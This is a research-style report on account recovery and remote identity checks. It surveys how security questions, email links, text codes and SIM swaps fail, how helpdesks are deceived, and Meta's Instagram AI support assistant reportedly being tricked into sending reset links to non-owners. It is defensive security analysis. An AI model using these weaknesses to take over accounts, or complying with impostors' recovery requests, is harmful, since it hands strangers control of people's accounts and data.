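# Measuring how much AI helps attackers take over accounts through recovery and identity checks

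## How account recovery and remote identity checks work

Account recovery restores access to an online account when its owner can no longer sign in the normal way, most often because they forgot a password or lost a phone. Remote identity verification means checking over the internet that a person is the one named in an identity document or record. The two overlap when, for example, a bank asks for a photograph of a passport and a selfie before it restores access to an account.

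Both processes have to admit people who lack the usual credentials, which makes them attractive to attackers, who lack them too. This problem predates current AI. In *A Comparative Long-Term Study of Fallback Authentication*, a 2019 workshop paper, Markert, Golla and colleagues cited the 2014 "Celebgate" hack, in which intruders took private photographs from celebrities' accounts, as a case of weak recovery undermining a whole system. The newer question is whether AI agents make it significantly easier than existing tools do to get through these processes by deception, a gain that researchers call uplift. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a telephone line. It chooses each action based on the result of the last one, so a person can give it a whole task instead of a single question.

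### Getting back into an account

OWASP's *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet*, guidance for developers from a non-profit security organisation, describes the usual steps for resetting a forgotten password. The user asks for a reset and enters a username or email address. The service replies with the same message whether or not the account exists, so that strangers cannot use the form to find out who has one. If the account exists, the service sends a link or short code through a recovery channel, which is the email address, phone number, contact or device it uses to confirm such requests. The link or code works once and soon expires. The user uses it to set a new password, then signs in as usual. The service closes any sessions still open on other devices, or offers to, which is especially important if an intruder was the reason for the reset. Finally, it emails the owner to say that the password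 has changed.

Nothing about the account should change until someone presents a valid code. OWASP warns in particular against locking an account when a reset request arrives, because anyone who knew the username could then lock the owner out.

The notice sent at the end of a recovery shortens the time an intruder has before the owner reacts, though it doesn't prevent the intrusion. In *Account Recovery (v3)*, a practitioner's guide, Saxe (2021) recommends sending it to every channel the user has agreed to. When the contact address itself changes, the old address should get the notice too, so that the owner can reverse a fraudulent change. The identity guidelines from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, require notice of every recovery.

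NIST treats a person who forgets a password but can still sign in with another credential as adding a new credential, and uses "recovery" only when the remaining credentials are not enough. Markert and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any return to an account after the main credential is lost or forgotten, and most research does the same.

The procedure can also differ from one request to the next. *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (2024) examines services that require different proof depending on how risky a request looks, whereas most earlier research treated recovery as a fixed sequence. One successful recovery from a laptop the service recognizes is therefore weak evidence of what proof a stranger would need.

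### Four kinds of proof

Account recovery is for users who can't provide their usual proof of identity, such as a phone they have lost. OWASP advises that users must always have some way to regain access, even if that means convincing support staff. The service therefore has to accept other proof, which falls into four broad kinds.

One is something the person knows, either the answer to a question chosen at sign-up or a detail from public or financial records. This works only if nobody else can guess the answer or look it up. Saxe describes an online share portal that his family used once a year to collect tax forms. He could never remember the password, so each year he signed in through recovery instead, by giving his mother-in-law's maiden name and his wife's date of birth. The portal never made him reset the password or notified the account holder.

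Another is control of a channel or device. Examples are emailed links, texted codes, codes passed on by trusted friends, recovery codes printed at sign-up, and spare security keys (small hardware devices that hold a cryptographic credential). Saxe compares the links and codes to paper concert tickets because they admit whoever carries them. Their safety depends on the mailbox, phone network or friends that deliver them, none of which the service controls. Standards bodies accept this more readily for recovery than for other uses. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* prohibits sending sign-in codes by email but allows it for recovery codes.

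The last resort is usually the judgement of support staff. Helpdesks often rely on soft evidence such as a name, address, date of birth or account opening date, according to Markert and colleagues, who regard this form of recovery as expensive and particularly insecure. Inside a company, the judgement may be better informed because a manager who knows the employee can vouch for them.

The last kind is an identity document together with a biometric, a measurement of the body such as the geometry of a face. A service can use this only if it already knows who owns the account. If someone opened an account under a nickname and never proved their legal identity, a passport cannot show that the account is theirs.

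### Why the easiest route sets the level

Saxe's rule is that recovery must be at least as secure as normal sign-in, and Markert and colleagues say the same. The reason is that the attacker can choose which route to attack. Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, used this reasoning to calculate how secure an account is. They drew each account as a graph of the credentials that open it and scored each credential low, medium or high. A route that requires several credentials together takes the highest score among them, because an attacker has to defeat them all. An account with alternative routes takes the lowest score among those routes, because an attacker needs only one.

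A passkey is a cryptographic sign-in credential that replaces the password. *How FIDO Works*, from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standard, explains that the user's device creates a pair of keys for one account at one site. The service receives the public key but never the private key. To sign in, the user unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device uses the private key to answer a challenge from the service. A look-alike site gets nothing it can reuse, and the user has no code that a caller could talk them into reading out. Shamas (2026), writing for the alliance, puts the number of passkeys in active use at about 5 billion, though passwords are still more common.

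If an account with a passkey also allows a reset by email, someone who controls the mailbox can confirm the recovery request and register a new passkey without using the old one. Büttner and Gruschka's scheme rates hardware security keys as high. If the passkey is also rated high and the mailbox low, the account scores min(high, low) = low. FIDO Alliance's *Create Passkey After Account Recovery Due To Forgot Password* illustrates a similar design, in which an email confirms the user, who then creates the new credential. The alliance leaves the choice of confirmation method to each service.

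Büttner and Gruschka applied their scoring to 185 real accounts at two large providers, using a survey from January 2023. At one provider, 76 of 94 participants had set a recovery email address, and no account scored high. Some scores may be too low, because the researchers could not inspect the mailboxes and scored even well-protected ones low as a worst case. The survey does show how often the security of one account depends on another.

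FIDO Alliance's *Recommended Account Recovery Practices for FIDO Relying Parties* (2019) described the whole system as only as strong as its weakest link. Çelebi (2026), in *Google and Microsoft warn passkeys alone are not enough*, quoted Microsoft making the same point: "Each account is only as secure as its weakest credential."

Users can copy some passkeys between devices through a cloud account. If someone loses every device, the company that stores the passkeys has to let them back into that account, and Saxe notes that the methods for doing this are not standardised. A website that accepts these passkeys therefore depends on a recovery process it did not design.

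### Inside a remote identity check

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the current NIST standard, divides an identity check into three steps. The service first works out which unique person the applicant claims to be. It then confirms that the identity evidence is genuine and the details are accurate. Last, it confirms that the evidence belongs to the applicant.

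A remote identity check starts with the applicant photographing a driving licence or passport during the session. Software reads the printed details, compares them with the machine-readable strip or barcode if there is one, and looks for signs of alteration. The service also checks the name, date of birth and document number against trustworthy records. A stolen but genuine document can pass all these checks, so the service then compares the applicant's face, from a selfie or short video, with the portrait on the document.

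A matching face could come from a photograph, so a liveness check tests whether the face or voice comes from a real person present at that moment. Some systems ask the applicant to turn their head, while others only analyse the image.

Attackers can target these stages in two ways. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a false face, document or recording to a genuine camera or microphone. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera or microphone and feeds false media straight into the verification software. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* treat every type of remote check, including video calls with trained staff, as vulnerable to injection to some degree. Liveness checks make injection harder because the forged media must also look live, but NIST does not consider them sufficient. Services are also supposed to look for evidence that the media came from a real sensor.

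NIST sets numerical limits for the automated stages, and they differ a lot:

| Stage | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Document authentication | at most 10% | at most 10% |
| Face comparison | at most 1 in 10,000 | at most 1 in 100 |
| Detection of presentation attacks | under 7% | no limit in this standard's list |

The figure for face comparison is the chance that one person's face happens to match another's, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed with a convincing image of the right face. The weaker limit on presentation attacks applies to that case, but it does not cover injection.

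The service also weighs risk signals about the circumstances of the attempt, such as whether the phone number recently moved to a new SIM card, how long the email account has existed, and whether one device is behind a suspicious number of applications. NIST recommends such checks partly to counter large-scale automated attacks, where a forged face might pass once but the pattern across hundreds of attempts reveals the operation.

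Staff get involved at different points depending on the type of identity check. In an unattended check, software handles the whole process, and a person reviews the case only if there is a problem. In an attended check, a trained agent watches the applicant over video and inspects the document. NIST also provides for "trusted referees", trained staff who can decide cases that the standard process cannot, such as when an applicant is homeless and has no documents or has recently changed their name.

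### Recovery is not enrolment

A service may use the same camera and software to enrol new applicants and to recover existing accounts. At first enrolment, it has only the applicant's document and outside records to go on. At recovery, it can draw on the account's history, including old contact addresses, known devices and perhaps a face image from the original check. NIST requires the service to confirm that the claimant matches the identity already on file. If the service has kept a good enough image or document copy, it may repeat only the last step of the identity check. It can also warn the account's owner, who can object if someone else is making the claim.

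The corresponding frauds differ too. Account takeover means gaining control of someone else's account, along with whatever money, messages or permissions it holds. Opening an account in a false name creates a new, empty account. The name may belong to a real person who has never used the service, or to nobody, as with a "synthetic" identity that a fraudster has invented or assembled from several people's details. Getting a forged document through enrolment is therefore weak evidence of how many existing accounts the same forger could take over, which can only be measured by testing the recovery process.

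### Security against lockout

Blessing, Hugenroth and colleagues say in *SoK*, a 2025 survey of sign-in and recovery methods, that whatever makes recovery easier for the user unavoidably makes it easier for an attacker. Saxe adds privacy as a third consideration. His bank can restore his access in a branch because it knows exactly who he is. A discussion site he uses knows much less about him, so if he lost his password, second-factor devices and backup codes, he would lose the account for good.

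Strict recovery rules can lock out legitimate users. In Büttner and Gruschka's survey, 27 of the 185 accounts could become inaccessible if the user lost a single means of access, which in 26 of those cases was their main phone. Büttner and Gruschka also point out that a phone on which everything depends can be enough by itself to get in. Losing access is more serious with end-to-end encrypted storage, because the provider does not hold the keys and cannot recover the data of a user who has lost theirs, however convincing the proof of identity.

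People rarely need recovery, which eases some of the tension. Markert and colleagues note that a service can therefore allow far fewer attempts than at normal sign-in, perhaps a few a day, and that speed matters less. A waiting period slightly inconveniences an honest user, but it gives the owner time to see the warning if an attacker started the recovery.

Identity checks can also lock out legitimate people, an error called false rejection. A system with error rates exactly at NIST's limits for document and face checks would reject about 11% of honest applicants on a first attempt, if errors at the two stages were independent (1 − 0.90 × 0.99). Many of those people will turn to support staff to get back into their accounts, so tightening the automated check can send more people, both legitimate users and attackers, to the route that relies on one person's judgement.

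## How security questions, email links and text-message codes fail

Automated recovery usually relies on one easily checked fact: the claimant knows the answer to a security question, can open an email inbox, or receives the messages sent to a phone number. Each can be true of someone who doesn't own the account.

### Security questions

A security question works only if the owner remembers the answer and nobody else can find it out. Researchers have tested both assumptions and found them unreliable.

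The largest dataset came from Google. In *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015) analysed hundreds of millions of Google users' answers to security questions, along with millions of attempts to recover accounts. They calculated how often an attacker who knew how common each answer was, but nothing about the individual, would guess correctly within a fixed number of tries. A single guess at an English speaker's favourite food would succeed 19.7% of the time. Bursztein and Caron (2015) gave that guess as pizza in *New Research*, a post on Google's security blog. With ten guesses, the attacker would name the birthplace of 39% of Korean-speaking users and the first teacher of nearly 24% of Arabic-speaking users.

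Questions whose answers should differ from person to person, such as a frequent flyer number, were less safe than they looked because many people answered them falsely. According to Bursztein and Caron, 37% of people did so on purpose, hoping to make their answers harder to guess. These users tended to invent the same false answers. A single guess at the frequent flyer number would succeed for 4.2% of English speakers, according to acolyer's summary of *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*. The chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN in one try is 1 in 10,000.

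Security questions also worked badly for account owners, as about 40% of English-speaking US users could not recall their answers when they needed them. The same group successfully used reset codes more than 80% of the time by text message and nearly 75% of the time by email. Recall was worst for the questions that looked most secure, at 22% for a library card number and 9% for a frequent flyer number.

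Asking two questions instead of one doesn't rescue the method. Google never did this, but Bursztein and Caron worked out what would have happened with the two easiest questions:

| Question | Owner remembers | Attacker succeeds within ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
| City of birth | 79% | 6.9% |
| Father's middle name | 74% | 14.6% |
| Both together | 59% | 1% |

The rates in the last row are roughly what multiplying the two questions' rates gives if the answers are independent (0.79 × 0.74 ≈ 0.58 and 0.069 × 0.146 ≈ 0.01). Adding the second question to the one about city of birth prevents about six in seven of the attacker's successes, but it also shuts out another 20 of every 100 honest users.

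All these figures concern strangers, but an earlier study also tested people who know the account owner. In *It's no secret*, Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009) had participants answer the questions then used by the four most popular webmail providers, and asked the participants' acquaintances to guess the answers. Acquaintances whom the participants would not have trusted with their email password guessed 17% of the answers. A stranger could guess 13% within five tries using only the most popular answers of other participants, though this was partly because the participants lived in the same area. Participants forgot 20% of their own answers within six months.

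Security questions of this kind have almost disappeared from automated recovery. By 2015, Google used them only as a last resort and never as sole proof of ownership. Wang, Arora and Reiter examined password resets at 48 major websites in autumn 2024 for *The 2FA Illusion* (2025). Only one site still asked a security question, and it also required access to the user's email.

### Email links and codes

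An emailed link or code shows that the claimant can read the mailbox at that moment. The service assumes that only the owner can.

In 2017, Li, Chen and colleagues went through the 500 most visited websites and found 239 where they could open an account and recover it (*Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications*). At 213 of those (89.1%), access to the registered mailbox was enough to reset the password.

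A new password doesn't always get an intruder in, so the researchers then excluded sites with other barriers. Twelve required a username that the mailbox didn't reveal, and seven more reacted to unusual sign-ins. That left 194 of the 239 sites (81.1%) where a person with access to the mailbox, and no other knowledge of the owner, could take over the account. To test for reactions to unusual sign-ins, the researchers used each account normally for a week, then signed in three weeks later from what appeared to be a different computer in a different country. Only 14 of all 239 sites reacted.

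Someone who takes over a mailbox can therefore take over many of the accounts linked to it. The six financial sites in the sample were the exception, since none allowed a reset by email alone, but the sample left out most online banks because they open accounts only for customers. Of 11 major email providers, four checked for unusual sign-ins, and one of those did so only if the user switched the check on.

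Li and colleagues repeated the survey in April 2019 and found the same recovery methods at 198 of the 239 sites. Wang and colleagues supply a more recent picture. Between August and October 2024 they set up accounts at 50 major websites in six industries, including shopping, social media, travel and finance, and recorded what each site required for signing in and for resetting a password. The two surveys allow a direct comparison of what was enough, by itself, to reset a password on an account without a second factor:

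| Sufficient alone | Li and colleagues, 2017 (239 sites) | Wang and colleagues, 2024 (48 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 89% | 90% |
| Text message or phone call | 17% | 60% |
| Security question | 5% | 0% |

Reliance on email has barely changed. Reliance on phones may have grown less than it appears, because the 2024 sample contains only very prominent sites. However, Li and colleagues had already noticed sites adding phone recovery by 2019. Fifteen of the sites let users sign in with a passkey alone, but none let them reset a password with one.

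A second factor, such as a texted code on top of the password, ought to break the link between the mailbox and the account. It often does. Of the 33 sites that offered one, only six would open to someone who had just the mailbox. But at 12 of the 33 (36.4%), one factor was still enough, whether that was the mailbox, the phone number or an authenticator app (an app that generates sign-in codes). The reason is a clash between two rules that look sensible separately. Write P for the password, S for a texted code and X for access to the account. The sign-in rule requires both factors, and the reset rule lets a texted code replace the password:

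P and S → X

S → P

Together, the two rules reduce to S → X. The user types two things at every sign-in, but an intruder needs only one of them. Wang and colleagues simplified the rules this way for every site in the sample, and so found cases they could not have found from either rule alone.

The study's figures cover the rules that sites apply openly but leave out the extra proof that some services demand when a request looks risky, so a stranger might face more obstacles than the researchers did. But only one of the 33 sites required a second factor, so many real accounts will have the weaker protection of the single-factor group.

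Owners may also learn of an intrusion late, because many services send warnings to the same mailbox they use for recovery, where an intruder can delete them.

### Text-message codes

A texted code shows that the claimant receives messages sent to a phone number. The service assumes that the number still reaches the account owner's phone, but the phone carrier controls which phone it reaches. In a SIM swap, an impostor gets the carrier to move the victim's number to the impostor's SIM card, the chip that links a phone to its number. The victim's phone loses service, and the impostor receives the victim's calls and codes.

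Lee, Kaiser and colleagues (2020) tested how well five US carriers guard against this in *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*. They opened ten prepaid accounts with each carrier and used every account for at least a week to build up a history. Between May and July 2019, research assistants phoned customer service and asked to move the number to a new SIM. They played an attacker who started with only the customer's name and phone number, and they read from a script without trying to charm or pressure anyone.

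The carriers moved the number in 39 of the 50 attempts. In nine of those, the caller had not answered any question correctly. In the other 30, the caller passed one check, which was enough no matter how many they had already failed. Some of the checks relied on account details that an outsider could influence, so even a correct answer was poor evidence of the caller's identity.

Lee and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound, because real attackers often know more about their victims and try harder. But it applies only to prepaid accounts, which made up about a fifth of US mobile connections at the time. The team could open only three contract accounts, each at a different carrier, and concluded very tentatively that some carriers might protect contract accounts better.

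The same researchers examined 145 websites that offered texted codes as a second factor. At 17 of them, some settings let an attacker take over an account with a SIM swap alone, because a text could also reset the password. Lee and colleagues reported the problem to all 17 companies and note in the published version that nine left it unfixed. The problem was still common in 2024. In Wang and colleagues' sample, control of the phone number was enough to take over an account at nine of the 33 sites with a second factor switched on, and at 31 of the 49 sites that allowed sign-in with a single factor. The two samples differ too much to show whether the share has risen.

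A thief who has the phone and can unlock it does even better. The codes and passkeys on the phone were enough at 23 of the 33 two-factor sites, and at all 33 if the phone also gave access to the owner's email. Two factors on one device protect against a remote attacker who has stolen a password, but much less against someone who has the device.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, responded to SIM swapping with new rules for carriers, published in the Federal Register (2023). Carriers must use secure methods to confirm a customer's identity before moving a number, and must tell the customer immediately when anyone asks for a move. The rules also require a procedure for failed attempts, an option for customers to lock their number, and staff training, according to the law firm HWG's overview, *New Rules for SIM Change and Number Port Out Requests* (2023).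 They cover prepaid accounts and companies that resell another carrier's service. Lee and colleagues had recommended most of these measures.

In July 2024 the FCC suspended the deadline for all of the rules until the federal Office of Management and Budget finished a review, according to TLP's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024). The office approved them on 15 January 2025, but according to Nelson Mullins' *CPNI Privacy Cyber Security and TCPA Update*, they take effect only after the FCC publishes a further notice. The 39 successes in 50 predate these events, so they are a poor guide to how often the same calls would work today.

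### When the second factor is lost

People lose phones, so any service that offers a second factor has to decide what to do when a user no longer has it. For *Adventures in Recovery Land* (2023), Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues set up second factors on 78 popular services and apps. During setup, 28 of them never mentioned that a user might lose the second factor. Sign-in pages usually had a clear link for a forgotten password but often had none for a lost phone.

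*We've Disabled MFA for You* (Amft, Krause and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a user of multi-factor authentication (MFA) loses the second factor. The researchers first read the help pages of 1,303 websites. The most common advice was to contact support (38% of sites) or to use backup codes saved in advance (35%). A quarter of the sites offered no public guidance. The researchers then opened accounts at 71 sites, some popular, some random and some chosen for unusual policies. A week or more later, they returned with the password and access to the mailbox, but without the second factor or any backup codes.

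The researchers recovered 37 of the 71 accounts and failed to recover 30, and four sites never replied. For 26 of the 37, access to the mailbox was enough. Six of the 71 accounts used email as the second factor, so the researchers still had that factor. Excluding those six, the mailbox replaced a missing second factor at 20 of 65 sites, or 31%. Wang and colleagues cite this study as showing that email alone recovered 52.1% of the accounts, but 52.1% is the share recovered by any means.

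At ten sites, the researchers got in after giving details about the account, such as when they had created it or where they usually signed in. Much of this information was public, easy to guess or available in the mailbox. Amft and colleagues compare the security of these checks to that of security questions, so most services still use in their support procedures a method they have dropped from their reset pages. Three sites made the claimant wait between three and 14 days while they sent repeated warnings to the registered address. Four removed the second factor as soon as the researchers asked.

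Ten other sites refused to make any exception, and 13 asked for sensitive proof, such as an identity document or a bank receipt, which the researchers declined to send. Sites gave inconsistent reasons for their decisions. Some said that no harm could come from letting the claimant into a barely used account, while others said the same about losing one. The test accounts held nothing of value, so sites might treat an account with money or years of messages differently.

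The researchers owned the accounts, so every refusal was a false rejection. Amft and colleagues report that Gerlitz and colleagues similarly regained about half of their accounts. Services were therefore locking out many genuine users while letting others past the second factor on the basis of an email.

### Flaws around the proof

A service can ask for reasonable proof and still handle the rest of the recovery badly. *Lost & Found*, a talk by Rao and Sonkeri (2025) at the Black Hat security conference, presented an audit method called ARTHA that covers everything from account creation to what happens after a recovery.

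The researchers chose 25 sites from the top 200 in Tranco, a ranking of a million popular websites often used in research. They left out the 13 most popular sites and chose partly by rank and partly at random. Their results cover 22 of the 25. Each site had to offer free accounts, its own sign-in and a second factor. The researchers excluded sites that require users to prove their real identity, such as banks. They ran nine groups of tests by hand, varying whether the account had a recovery address, whether the user had confirmed it, whether a second factor was on, and whether the request came from a familiar device.

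The audit considers three adversaries. Two already control the victim's recovery channel, but one wants to stay in the account unnoticed while the other wants to seize it and shut the owner out. The third knows the victim's email address or phone number but has no access to it, and can only flood the victim with recovery messages or make the service lock the account.

All 22 sites had at least one of the 15 weaknesses that Rao and Sonkeri identified. Some were design mistakes. For example, a site might send recovery codes to an address the user had never confirmed, so a typo at sign-up could give a stranger access to the account. Or it might leave existing sessions open after a recovery, so an owner who was already signed in would see no sign that someone else had got in.

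Other weaknesses came from the sites' policies. Sites ignored the second factor during recovery, asked for it only afterwards, or waived it on a device they recognised. Some let the user skip setting a new password or reuse the old one. This is convenient for honest users, but after a takeover the owner's password still works, so nothing seems wrong to the owner. Some recovery codes lasted a week, and others still worked after use. Sites also failed to alert users to some security changes or to limit the number of recovery requests. Several of these practices go against OWASP's guidance on password resets.

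"At least one weakness at every site" is a less dramatic finding than it sounds, because the weaknesses range from ignoring the second factor to having no activity log, and either is enough for a site to count. The two adversaries who get into an account also start with control of its recovery channel, so for them the flaws mostly affect how long they can stay, whether the owner notices and who ends up in control. These effects matter especially when the intruder is a partner or stalker with access to the victim's phone, a case that Rao and Sonkeri stress. Such a person needs no code, special tools or inside knowledge to exploit the flaws.

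### Which attacks took time

AI agents can make an attack much cheaper only if a person's time was a large part of its cost. *What's in a Name?*, a 2010 paper about security questions based on names, distinguishes a targeted attack, aimed at one person whom the attacker can research, from a "trawling" attack, aimed at anyone whose account happens to open.

Trawling with popular answers never took much work. To learn which foods people name most often, the Google team paid 1,000 people on a crowdsourcing service to answer the question. This took less than a day and cost $100, according to acolyer, and the team could use the resulting list to guess the answers of any number of users. The main obstacle was the limit that a service set on guesses, which AI does not raise.

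Researching the answers to security questions takes time, and an attacker has to do it again for each victim. Bonneau and colleagues give the example of the 2008 break-in to the email account of Sarah Palin, then a candidate for US vice-president, where the questions were about her date of birth and where she had met her husband. An AI agent that can search and read could do much of this work. But few services still rely on questions like these for automated resets. The time saved would matter more where staff ask for personal or account details, as the carriers did in 2019 and some websites did in Amft and colleagues' test.

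The hard part of exploiting email recovery is getting into the mailbox. After that, a reset takes a few clicks, and the flaws that Rao and Sonkeri describe are just as easy to exploit. Attackers had mailbox passwords in bulk long before current AI. Li and colleagues cite a security firm's 2016 estimate that criminals held more than 200 million email logins. An attacker with a working login has little use for an AI agent at this stage. AI would help mainly by making it easier to break into new mailboxes, such as through phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into giving up their passwords. Ordinary scripts could always flood a victim with recovery requests.

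SIM swaps are different because each phone number takes at least one call. Lee and colleagues' assistants made 50 calls to move 39 numbers, and because they only followed a script, the calls mainly required their time. An AI agent that could hold such a conversation would save much of that time, but it would not help at a carrier that refused every caller without the right PIN. Recovering an account after losing the second factor often took correspondence too, usually a few emails per account. In both cases, an attacker would spend most of their time dealing with an employee.

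## How support staff and AI support assistants are deceived

Helpdesk employees can do things that no reset page will do: set a new password, remove a lost second factor and register a replacement phone, sometimes in one call. Companies give them these powers to help people locked out by automated controls, but an employee who believes an impostor can make the same changes for the impostor.

### Why a phone call can beat stronger controls

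*Scattered Spider* (2023) describes how one criminal group deceives helpdesk staff. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the advisory with partners in Canada, Australia and the UK, and updated it in July 2025. The group targets large companies and the contractors that run their helpdesks. Its members have posed as employees and persuaded staff to reset a password and move the second factor to a device the group controls. They often take over single sign-on accounts, so one mistaken reset can give them access to many of a company's systems.

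The group began with broad phishing campaigns and later moved to calls about specific people. According to the FBI and CISA, a single impersonation often takes several calls, some made only to gather information. The callers also use social media, commercial databases and leaked records.

That preparation works because helpdesks tend to ask for facts rather than secrets. Like the answer to a security question, an employee number or a manager's name is something others can find out, and it is hard to change after a leak. Staff are also less consistent than a reset page, which stops accepting answers after too many wrong ones. In Lee and colleagues' test of mobile carriers, staff let callers keep trying.

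Staff are also under pressure to help, because most people who ring a helpdesk are who they say they are, and an employee who can't sign in can't work. Consumer services face outside pressure as well. In March 2024, 41 US attorneys general wrote to Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, about a rise in account takeovers and asked it to respond better to users who had lost their accounts (New Hampshire Department of Justice, *Attorney General Formella Joins Bipartisan Coalition Calling on Meta*, 2024). Making recovery easier would meet that demand, but it would also help impostors.

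### Two retailers and a lawsuit

Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks & Spencer, told MPs in July 2025 that intruders had entered the company's systems on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation" (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He said the impostor had posed as a particular person, using that person's details, and that the entry also involved a third party. Norman did not say whom the impostor had deceived or what proof they had accepted, and a criminal investigation was still under way.

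Marks & Spencer noticed the intrusion on 19 April. Norman estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance and other recoveries. Much of that came from shutting down and rebuilding systems, including the website, whose closure cost about £10 million in profit a week. A successful impersonation can lead to losses this large, but their size doesn't indicate how difficult the impersonation was.

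The Co-op, another British retailer, was attacked the same month and gave a more specific account. Rob Elsey, its chief digital information officer, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that someone had impersonated a colleague, answered several security questions correctly and got the colleague's account reset. The misuse began about an hour later, and the Co-op's monitoring detected it within minutes. The intruders still copied members' names, addresses and dates of birth, which are the kind of facts other helpdesks ask for.

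Clorox, a US maker of cleaning products, alleges that its helpdesk made no identity check. In July 2025 it sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran the desk, for $380 million over an attack in August 2023. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) attributes the attack to Scattered Spider and quotes the complaint as saying that Cognizant "was not duped by any elaborate ploy". Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) describes three partial transcripts in the complaint, in which staff allegedly reset passwords without asking even for an employee number or a manager's name.

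Clorox says it had given its contractor, Cognizant, straightforward procedures for authenticating callers, as CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication* reports. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of helpdesk services and that it performed them reasonably. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit continue. The ruling did not establish that the allegations are true.

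The companies' descriptions of these attacks deserve some suspicion because both have a motive for their choice of words. Norman called the impersonation sophisticated while rebutting press suggestions that Marks & Spencer had left itself vulnerable. Clorox, which calls the attack on its helpdesk simple, wants damages from its contractor.

How much AI could help an attacker depends partly on how hard these calls were. If a desk resets passwords for anyone who asks, an AI agent can save the attacker only a few minutes on the phone. It could save more time at a desk that asks questions, because the attacker has to research each employee first. An AI-generated voice might also help where staff know the employee being impersonated. But the attackers succeeded using telephones and other people's personal data, and neither the FBI and CISA's account of the calls nor the two retailers' answers about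 how the intruders got in mentions AI.

### The Instagram recovery assistant

Some services now use an AI model for part of the helpdesk's work. In March 2026, Meta expanded its AI support on Facebook and Instagram, promoting it as practical help with account recovery, password resets and security settings. Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms* quotes the product page as offering "solutions, not just suggestions". One of the tools, High Touch Support, sent people who were locked out of Instagram a link to set a new password.

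From about 17 April, the tool sent such links to people who did not own the accounts. Meta discovered the problem on 31 May and reported it to Maine's attorney general on 5 June. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the notice listed 20,225 affected people, 30 of whom lived in Maine. According to some reports, the takeovers continued into early June.

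The exact total is uncertain. Whittaker treats 20,225 as a minimum, The Decoder writes of "up to" 20,225 accounts, and SecurityWeek describes the people as potentially affected. *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026), from the consumer-claims website ClaimDepot, says that the figure covers only the United States and that Meta also notified Vermont. If that is right, the worldwide number could be higher.

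Intruders could read private messages and see contact details, dates of birth and linked accounts, although Meta said it did not know what information anyone had viewed. Many victims had rare usernames, made up of a single letter or common word, that people buy and sell. Other hijacked accounts were prominent, including the Obama White House account, which briefly displayed pro-Iranian images. Some victims complained that after losing access they had no effective way to reach a human at the company.

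Meta and the press explain the failure differently. In its notice, Meta says that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate code path. That code failed to check whether the email address a person supplied matched the one on the account, so the system sent the reset link to an address that had never belonged to the account. Press reports describe people tricking the chatbot. Computing writes that attackers persuaded it to change the recovery details, and Gizmodo writes that they convinced it to link their own email addresses. These accounts draw partly on videos that circulated among hackers and security researchers.

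In both versions, someone asked for a reset they were not entitled to and the assistant complied. The versions differ on whether the model could have prevented it. In Meta's account, the model's judgement hardly mattered. The attacker did not have to persuade it to skip a check, because no check was working, and an ordinary web form connected to the same code would have failed in the same way. In the press account, the model had some control over whether a new address was accepted, and made the wrong decision. Meta has the system logs and made its statement in a regulatory filing, which counts in favour of its version, but it also has a commercial reason to blame a coding error rather than a gullible assistant.

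Meta's repairs fit its explanation. *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Meta disabled the tool and the faulty code, cancelled all outstanding reset links and made affected users pass a security check before they could return. Meta promised not to relaunch the tool until the system compares the address with the account's records before starting any reset. This check is a fixed rule, so it does not depend on how the model handles a conversation. Meta also said it was reviewing similar recovery processes across its other platforms.

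According to Muncaster, someone with a misdirected link could sign in only if the account's owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. The link replaced the password but not the second factor. This process was stricter than the human support that Amft and colleagues encountered at some websites, but it protected only users who had turned on two-factor authentication.

In this case the AI belonged to the service. The reports describe people typing requests to a support assistant, which took little skill and no AI of their own. They would have received the link with or without an AI agent, so the incident is not evidence that AI helps attackers. However, a tally of "AI-related" account takeovers could easily count all 20,225 as such evidence.

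It does show how a gatekeeper can make attacks easier or harder for every attacker. The 20,225 accounts over the 45 days from 17 April to 31 May average about 450 a day. A SIM swap takes at least one phone call per victim, whereas an automated assistant can hold many conversations at once, so a single fault can let attackers into thousands of accounts before anyone notices. If researchers compared AI-assisted attacks on the faulty assistant with earlier attacks on human staff without AI, they would attribute the reduced effort to the attackers' AI when it really came from the service's mistake.

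### Can a model tell an impostor from an owner?

If Meta's explanation is right, the Instagram case doesn't show how well a model would judge a claimant when the model makes the decision. Several experiments published in 2026 offer some evidence, though the model has different jobs in them, from advising a possible victim to holding the victim's passwords.

In *Beyond Detection* (August 2026), Xu, Zafar and colleagues tested whether a model would warn someone while a deception was still unfolding. They wrote 300 fictional conversations between a person looking to rent a home and someone offering one. The offer was genuine in 60 of them. Each of the other 240 had one problem: the contact was an impostor, had no control over the property, had not offered enough evidence, or sent the renter to an unauthorised payment or application channel. Five models read each conversation in up to five parts.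 After each part, the model chose to continue, verify, warn or stop, and named the problem it suspected.

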